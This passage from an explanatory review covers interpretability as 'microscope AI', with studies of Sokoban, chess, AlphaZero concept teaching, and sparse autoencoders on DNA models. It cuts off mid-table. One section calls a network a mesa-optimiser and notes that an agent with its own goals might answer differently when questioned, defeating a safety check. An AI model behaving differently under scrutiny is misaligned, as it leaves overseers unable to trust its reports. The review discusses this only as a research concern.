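A year later, much of the same team found that no probe was necessary. In each layer, the 32 numbers on a square belong to 32 channels, each covering the whole board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) and identified 59 as path channels. High activation in a path channel on a given square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Of the other channels, eight mark objects, eight collect the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

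When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels redirected moves 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier probe did. Editing the player's channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. The probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

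The network constructs its paths with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how activation on one square affects the squares around it:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player in the picture, and activate path channels next to them.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these paths. If "push right" is active on a square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel extends paths from the targets in the opposite direction. Weaker kernels add turns.
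3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels spread it back along a path that leads nowhere, which erases the path and lets another take its place.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger remains.

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model, because they encode where a box ends up after each push. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four other networks they trained separately. They also got a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the kernels 1.4 times as strong.

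This study explains a model's workings much more fully than the taxi or Othello studies did. But as with the taxi map, the researchers recognised what they found partly because they already knew the rules.

The path channels also resemble a value function, because stronger activation for a path makes the network more likely to choose it, but they do not record the penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because that path connects to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer one. Someone who read the activations as estimates of reward would therefore compare the paths incorrectly. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares whole plans by value, though its conclusion that there is no explicit search came with low confidence. The later work did find competition between pieces of path.

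Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that pursues a goal through its own internal search. This is relevant to Hubinger's condition that developers of a microscope verify that their predictor performs no optimisation. Researchers were able to find an internal search process in a network with 1.29 million parameters, after several years of work on one puzzle game.

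### Recovering a transition model from an agent's choices

The Sokoban studies show that one agent learned part of a transition model. According to a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, every sufficiently capable agent must have learned one, and people can recover it without looking at the activations. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that do not change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
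- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- People can give the agent goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

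The fishery example shows how to recover the model. Suppose an agent manages the fishery for many seasons, and a depleted stock can recover. Someone wants to find the probability that a healthy stock stays healthy after a heavy catch. The true value is 0.2. They let the agent choose between two goals, each requiring ten heavy catches from a healthy stock, not necessarily in a row. It can aim for the stock to stay healthy after at most *r* of those catches, or after more than *r*. The two goals start with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing.

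The person repeats the question with *r* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. "At most 1" would succeed 38 per cent of the time and "at most 2" 68 per cent, so an ideal agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 0 or 1 and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 2. Two out of ten gives the estimate of 0.2. The person doesn't have to let the agent catch any fish, because its first choice is enough.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is nevertheless limited. Writing *P* for the true probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

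| estimate − *P* | ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.2, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.32 / (50 × 0.9)), or about 0.084. The estimate is then at most 0.284. That is safely below 0.4, the level above which the cooperative should choose the heavy catch. Other values give:

| True probability | Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
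| 0.2 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 451 | 0.9 | 0.084 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.0067 |

At depth 6, the estimate could be as high as 0.47, which would lead the cooperative to the wrong choice. Increasing the depth improves the estimate much more than making a good agent perfect. It can even make up for poor performance, since an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one gives equally good estimates at depth 451. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the possible error is more than six times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard without having learned much about rare accidents.

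The procedure recovers an interventional prediction, which a predictor trained on the skippers' records could not supply. Suppose an agent had learned the misleading figure of 0.6 from those records and had to choose between "at most 3" and "more than 3" out of ten. It would choose "more than 3", which succeeds 12 per cent of the time, over "at most 3", which succeeds 88 per cent of the time. The agent would therefore fail the competence assumption unless δ were very large.

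The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. If the only goal is a healthy stock next season, the agent chooses the light catch whether the chances under the two actions are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5, because it needs to know only which action is better, not by how much.

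### How far the theorem reaches

The competence assumption is hard to meet, because real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent always failed at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the formula predicts.

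*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions by allowing agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. Randomness makes the estimates less precise. For a fully observed fishery with *P* = 0.2, depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.16, almost twice the original. This version also requires a failure rate below one half, so greater depth can no longer compensate for a very poor agent. Another result in the paper requires competence at far fewer goals, rather than at every goal of a given depth.

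Sokoban does not meet the theorem's original assumptions. The player can't get a box out of a corner, so some states are unreachable from others, and the network accepts only one goal. Many of the decisions for which people would most want advice are also irreversible, so the Sokoban studies are useful evidence about cases the theorem doesn't cover. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study also found signs of plans in a second, non-recurrent type of network. But researchers found only parts of a transition model, and only in the recurrent type.

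The theorem's procedure uses the agent's behaviour to estimate each transition separately, whereas the plan extension kernels express the same knowledge as a rule that applies on every square. A complete table of transitions would be impractically long, because an empty 8 by 8 Sokoban board with four boxes and a player has about 38 million possible arrangements. However, the procedure needs no labelled examples and no access to the agent's activations. The activations must contain the information in some form, since the agent's choices depend on them, but the theorem does not show where that information is or prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

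The recovered probabilities describe the environment as it is now. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. The agent would also need that causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment, and a person would need it to plan changes to how the environment works.

### Why a predictor may have no plan

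The theorem shows that a competent agent must contain a transition model, but a predictor with a perfect transition model need not contain a policy or a planner. The Othello network trained on random games could track the board almost perfectly without distinguishing good moves from bad ones. Predictors trained on data from people or programs that plan can contain plans, though this isn't guaranteed. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a chess network and of planned rhymes in a language model.

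A planner can in principle close this gap, but the computation can be enormous. Sokoban's public rules give every player a perfect transition model, yet many levels are still very hard. Guez and colleagues compared two methods on their hardest levels. A larger version of their network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A powerful tree search that used a smaller trained network to suggest moves solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours.

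The agent's advantage in Sokoban is therefore a fast way of finding solutions, learned from a billion steps of training, rather than extra information about the world. People who plan from a predictor have to find solutions themselves or use a search program.

### Whether reading an agent's plans avoids agents

One response is to train an agent, read out its plans or its transition model, and never let it act after training. This would avoid some of the dangers of using agents, but it would not meet Olah's original aim, because somebody would still have to build an agent and risk accidents during training.

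How much this matters depends on where the agent learns. A Sokoban agent can practise in a simulator without harming anyone. But a simulator is already a transition model, so the only new things to extract are good plans and the agent's method of finding them. If no simulator exists, the agent may have to practise in the real world, where its mistakes can do harm. It could also learn from records, as Richens and colleagues' test agents did from sequences of random actions, but a predictor could learn the transition probabilities from the same records without anyone training a system to pursue goals.

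Extracting a transition model from an agent therefore makes most sense when the agent already exists. Richens and colleagues suggest it mainly as a safety measure, because people could use the recovered model to check the agent's plans in domains they do not understand well. But the check relies on the agent's choices, and an agent with goals of its own might choose differently when questioned. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives, which a safety check would need to establish. Reading the activations would provide some independent evidence.

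*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to build better agents by training language models to simulate the environments agents work in, either as separate simulators or as part of the agent.

For an agent like the Sokoban player, the most practical use of a read-out may be to let a person inspect a plan while it can still be changed. The person could then make the moves themselves, with the agent only advising. This would suit irreversible decisions that allow time for inspection, provided that the agent had finished planning and its activations were as easy to read as those of a small network playing a game with known rules.

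## Chess: play without search, and concepts taught to grandmasters

As in Sokoban, the rules of chess are public, so every player starts with a perfect transition model. But players lack a reliable value function and the time to search. A predictor could make up for both if it learned to forecast the result of a long search. Some researchers have built such predictors, and others have tried to teach some of the world's best players what a chess program learned.

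### Forecasting the result of a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took every position from 10 million human games on the chess website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time.

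They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program gets a prediction for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction, without looking at possible replies. The researchers compared the largest transformer with other engines in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles, of which only 1.33 per cent began from a position in the training data. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 91 per cent.

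| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
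| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

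A prediction can therefore replace a lot of search during play. But the transformer is 412 Elo points below the engine that labelled its data, so it would score only about 8.5 points in 100 games against that engine. Search also adds 440 Elo points to Leela's better network.

More importantly, the transformer learned a value function that Stockfish had computed by search, so the results of planning were already in the data. Ruoss and colleagues point out that this kind of training requires a strong oracle from the start and is unlikely to produce a model much better than that oracle. They count this as a safety advantage because it limits the risk of unexpected new abilities. But it is a serious limitation for people who hope to avoid building planners, because in a field with no equivalent of Stockfish, someone would first have to build one to label the data.

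Stockfish evaluated every legal move, including blunders that no strong player would make, so the labels also cover actions that are missing from records of skilled play. The lack of such actions in its training data spoiled the taxi model trained on shortest routes.

Predictors trained without such labels are much worse at finding good moves. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model from 2023 that had learned chess only from text. It solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess.

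Other networks predict the move a person will play rather than the best move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts a human player's move from the position, the recent moves and both players' ratings. It is right 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent for the best earlier model. This could help someone prepare for a particular opponent or teach beginners. Entering a high rating is much like requesting a high return from a Decision Transformer. There would be little reason to trust the prediction for a rating higher than any person's, because the training games contain no examples of people playing at that level.

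A value function can be accurate without providing a plan. Ruoss and colleagues recorded the chance of winning as 100 per cent whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, however many moves away it was. In a winning position, the transformer may therefore give several moves the same top score, start one winning line and switch to another on the next turn. It sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won. To fix this, the researchers called Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, so the playing program still used some search.

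### Stronger networks without search

Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks play better without search than their own transformers. They also cite a 2024 report by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, in which newer transformers of similar size beat theirs with less computation.

Monroe and colleagues attribute part of the difference to geometry. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained receives the board as a line of symbols, and its design weakens the connection between symbols that are far apart. Opposite corners are the furthest apart in that line, although a bishop can move between them in one turn. The newer design treats each square as a separate input and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. As with planetary orbits, a network learned more when its designers built in some of the problem's structure.

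This design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. However, those results are for the full engine, which still uses search.

Leela's training also depends on search. Like MuZero, the engine learns from games against itself, training a policy network to predict the search's choices and a value network to predict the winner. This lets Leela's networks go beyond human play without labels from a stronger engine, but producing them required building and running an agent.

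### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that predicts the results of a search might recognise patterns or work through some of the moves itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a Leela policy network with 109 million parameters works through moves. They ran the already trained network without any search, after fine-tuning it slightly so that it needed only the current position.

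The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. Each has a single best line, consisting of the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's second move and sometimes more. They trained a probe to predict which square the player's second move would go to, given the first move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

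They then tested whether the network uses this information. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Next, they ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. Replacing the eleventh-layer activations for the square of the player's later move lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the squares not directly involved, replacing the activations for the one with the largest effect would on average have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

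One component seems to carry information from the later move back to the first. It contains 4,096 numbers that control how much each square draws on each of the others. In over a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing the one number that links the two moves had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines of play, and they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles. A probe could still detect the player's fourth move, six half-moves after the first, but with low accuracy. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it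 considers both. But the results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The component Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less otherwise.

These studies show that a network trained to predict a planner's choices can learn to do some planning. They are less useful as a source of advice, because the 92 per cent figure applies to puzzles that the network solves, and a person who wants its later moves can play the first move and the expected reply on the board and run the network again.

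### Right answers that the network discards

A read-out would be more valuable if it contained information missing from the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They passed each layer's activations directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would output if it stopped at that layer. After twelve of the fifteen layers, it played at a rating of 1117, compared with 2268 for the whole network. Yet in some puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move and the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using much the same strict filters as Jenner and colleagues.

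The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. In 87.3 per cent of them, the solution involved giving up a piece, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

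They also checked whether the training had rewarded the wrong move. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The network was therefore predicting the search poorly in a kind of position that is rare in ordinary games.

This supports microscope AI in one respect, because the network's internals sometimes contain a better plan than its output, just as the taxi model contained a better map than its routes suggested. But a user would still have to know when to trust an earlier layer over the last one, and the earlier layers are much weaker players overall. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of the player's winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. In chess, it would therefore be easier to compare the two resulting positions, which would usually expose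 the mistake without any interpretability tool. With enough search, the full engine solves these puzzles too.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

People can get more lasting value from a chess program if they learn ideas from it that apply in new positions. They can do that only if they can understand its internal concepts. In a comment on Hubinger's post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, but called this wild speculation because he had not been able to examine the network.

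AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself, so nothing in its training encouraged it to represent the game as people do. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes for a wide range of human concepts, such as king safety, on versions of the network saved at different stages of training.

The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), reports that probes could accurately predict many of these concepts from the trained network. Many became predictable around the time AlphaZero's opening play was developing rapidly. A method that needs no labels also found several interpretable patterns in the activations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, analysed how AlphaZero's style of play had changed.

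This shows that the network's concepts overlap with human ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from such a network. But probes find only concepts that somebody has already labelled, so researchers needed another method to learn something new from AlphaZero.

### Finding concepts that people do not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed one. They looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. Its search produces a favoured line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers recorded the network's activations along both and searched for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfies

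*v* · *z*⁺<sub>t</sub> ≥ *v* · *z*⁻<sub>t</sub> at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the favoured line and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected line. In words, positions on the favoured line score at least as high on *v* throughout. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that pass, the method prefers those that use few of the network's numbers, because the researchers wanted each concept to be as simple as possible.

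They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. Most of the resulting directions were of no use to a student, and two filters removed them:

- **Teachable.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions that exemplify the concept. They trained it to copy the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which usually helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
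- **Novel.** They ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed a further 27.1 per cent.

About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Passing the teachability test is good evidence that a concept is useful, because the test measures performance on new positions and has a sensible comparison. The novelty test is weaker. It shows that AlphaZero's games express a pattern better than a sample of human games does, but grandmasters may already know an idea that rarely appears in games. In one example, Schut and colleagues say the basic manoeuvre was already known but AlphaZero's use of it was new.

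In that example, the natural move is to bring a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacks from another square, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moves the bishop to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the opposing king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

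### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player chose a move in each puzzle, with no help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, along with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search.
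3. The player chose moves in new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives the results as percentages without linking them to names. The counts below follow from those percentages and the number of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
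| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2–5% of the time if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because puzzles on the same concept resemble each other and each player answered many puzzles.

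A bigger problem is that the human study had no control group, although Schut and colleagues did compare their student networks with others trained on random positions. The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's answer often breaks the usual principles. That would raise their scores even if they didn't understand a particular concept. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, since the player with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least.

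A second group of players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested the more general explanation. Giving half of the players the third-phase puzzles first would have controlled for differences in difficulty. But few people play at this level and each puzzle takes a long time to analyse, so a large trial would be hard to arrange.

The players' comments provide some further evidence of learning. They called some of AlphaZero's ideas new or unnatural and could explain afterwards why they worked. The grandmaster who studied the bishop manoeuvre found none of the four solutions at first and two of four later. The player who studied another concept, giving up material for space, did not seem to learn it, finding AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejecting it in a later one. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another,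 so the scores may understate what they had learned.

### What the interpretability tool contributed

The grandmasters saw positions, moves and lines of play, which are AlphaZero's ordinary output, but never the concept vectors. The interpretability tool selected the examples and grouped them by a shared idea, and the players had to work out the idea for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the peer-reviewed version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say that these concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. They describe one, roughly, as pieces manoeuvring across the whole board, a description that would not help anyone choose a move.

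Teaching by example is normal in chess, but it makes the result harder to apply elsewhere, since the students were among the few people able to infer a subtle principle from four examples. It is also unclear how much the concept vectors helped. A coach could collect positions where a strong engine disagrees with a slightly weaker one and show players the stronger engine's analysis, without looking inside either engine. The study did not compare its method with this kind of training.

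The study also does not show that learned concepts can replace an agent. After the lessons, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choice in fewer than half of the puzzles, and nobody measured whether they won more games. Schut and colleagues accept that people cannot acquire AlphaZero's computing power, which accounts for part of its strength. Somebody also had to train an agent first, as with the Sokoban player. The method could still be worthwhile where people have to make the decisions themselves, as in a chess tournament.

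### The comparison with Go

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed Go as a test of microscope AI in a later review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Programs stronger than AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players, had by then been freely available for a couple of years. They had changed how people played in the corners of the board, and players used their recommended moves and estimates of the chance of winning to review their own games. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had obtained from the programs' internals, although some researchers had tried to visualise them. He was unsure whether this was because too few people had tried.

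Sandmann and colleagues cite a later study, published by Haoxing Du in 2023, of how the superhuman Go program Leela Zero handles ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board that every beginner learns. Because people already understood ladders, the grandmaster study is a better answer to Filan's challenge, though it comes from chess and its evidence is limited.

His observation also points to an alternative to microscope AI. Wherever a strong program is available, people can learn a great deal from its answers, with almost no effort and without knowing how it works. Schut and colleagues say that chess players, too, have mostly learned from engines by asking them about particular positions. A read-out is worth the effort only if people learn something from it that they would not have picked up from the answers, or learn it faster.

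Filan suggested looking at the last stage of a Go game, for which mathematicians have worked out an exact theory. As far as he knew, nobody could say whether Go programs had learned it. Because the right answers are known, researchers could check there whether their tools recover a correct theory before relying on them in parts of the game that no one has solved.

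## Biology models: discoveries read out of predictors

Biology comes closer to Olah's proposal than chess does. Developers can train a network on DNA or protein sequences without building an agent, and nobody has written down most of the rules it might learn. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that standard statistical methods usually assume linear relationships and can't handle very large, mixed data sets. They argue that neural networks can handle such data, but had little scientific value while nobody could interpret them. Their examples of microscope AI include the grandmaster study and an image network that researchers used to discover previously unknown features of an immune cell's shape that help predict its proteins.

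### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. *InterPLM* (2024) reports this problem in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as other language models learn from text. It addresses the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of features. With *x* for a list of activations,

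*z*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, *w*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>)

*x* ≈ *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

*z*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature *i*, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction it adds to the activations. Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* to make the reconstruction accurate. A penalty on the sum of the strengths keeps most of them at zero. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes such a version for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. It turns the 2,560 numbers for each position in a protein into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active.

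People usually interpret a feature by looking for what the sequences that activate it have in common. GPT-5 did this for all 16,384 ESMC features and wrote a description of each, assigning 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalysis. However, a language model will usually produce a description whether or not the feature means anything, and it describes features in terms of the biology it already knows.

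The features also depend on researchers' choices. The ESMC autoencoder has 6.4 features for every number in the original activations, while *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* uses 32. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* notes that its features partly reflect the model's earlier fine-tuning on heat stability. Changing such choices could change the list of candidate discoveries produced from the same data.

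*InterPLM* identified thousands of interpretable features, including ones for binding sites and structural motifs. These features match concepts biologists already had. They could help label an unfamiliar protein but don't add a new principle of biology.

### Known and unknown DNA in Evo 2

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a model on 9.3 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA) from all the main branches of life. The model, Evo 2, learned to predict the next letter from up to a million earlier ones, without any labels for genes. The team, which included researchers from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, also trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer.

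To find meaningful features, they looked for ones that were unusually active in stretches of DNA containing a known element. They found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for spiral and sheet structures in proteins, and for mutations that disrupt a gene's code. The features for gene structure also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data. But this search, like a probe, depends on existing labels.

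One feature activates on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also activated on regions that contain genes typical of prophages but that geNomad, a standard detection program, had not marked as viral. Brixi and colleagues suggest that such features could help find unexplored biological systems.

The same feature activates on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence against later infections, and it still activates when researchers scramble those pieces. Brixi and colleagues take this as evidence that Evo 2 associates the stored pieces with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. But the scrambled sequences don't come from any virus, so the feature's activation doesn't prove that a virus is present.

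Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, provide an independent test. They ran the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it marked the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad | about 0.79 |
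| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's prophage feature | 0.636 |

A single feature, which the autoencoder found without labels, does nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task. That is impressive, but a biologist looking for prophages would do better with the conventional program.

The scores may be slightly unfair to all the methods, because the list of verified prophages is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues examined 305 unlisted regions that at least two DNA models had flagged. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones, based on the genes in each region. The other 191 had weak signals, looked like other mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral. The likely and possible prophages are reasonable candidates for laboratory work, but they came from the models' classifications, and finding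 them didn't require a sparse autoencoder.

### Forecasting the effect of a mutation

A map of genes and prophages describes the present state of a genome, but planning a change to it requires a forecast of what the change would do. Evo 2's ordinary output can provide that forecast. Researchers change a letter in the sequence and check whether the model assigns the new version a lower probability, which suggests that the mutation is harmful.

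The training data suit this purpose better than the records of doctors or skippers do. Mutations arise largely independently of whether they help, and harmful ones tend to die out, so evolution amounts to many experiments. Brixi and colleagues found that the forecasts correlated with laboratory measurements of mutations in proteins and RNA. They found no correlation for proteins of viruses that infect humans. The developers had deliberately excluded such viruses from the training data, so in this case the information was missing.

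They also trained a neural network on Evo 2's activations to recognise mutations that disable BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. On mutations held back from training, its AUROC was 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen disabling mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one (chance level is 50%). This classifier is a probe that forecasts the result of a specific change, which comes close to reading out part of a transition model. But its training labels came from laboratory experiments on BRCA1 that had already tested many of the changes.

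### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the neuroscience company Prima Mente, makes a stronger claim to novelty. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease. The study examined Pleiades, Prima Mente's 7-billion-parameter model, which learned to predict and reconstruct human DNA sequences and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, fragments that circulate in the blood.

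Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to predict whether a person had Alzheimer's disease. The data came from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis, with patients and controls matched by age and sex. The classifier worked well, but nobody knew what it relied on. Goodfire and Prima Mente investigated in four steps:

1. They trained probes on the activations for single DNA fragments. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but were less successful with its place in the genome.
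2. They trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much a small change in each feature would alter the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. They examined how the activations change with length. Fragments of increasing length lie along a U-shaped curve, which has distinctive points at lengths with a known biological meaning. One is 167 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools in a cell's nucleus, including the short stretch that links it to the next.
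4. They built a simple classifier without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. To reduce differences caused by laboratory handling, they converted these to ranks within each person. They then resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that the selection procedure chose at least 90 times. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combined the 11.

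People can use the result without the original model, as with the law of gravity that researchers recovered from a network trained on orbits. They can also see exactly which measurements the result depends on.

The researchers tested the simple classifier on 25 people from another group, who differed mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they used the same selection procedure on methylation and on estimates of which cell types the fragments came from:

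| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
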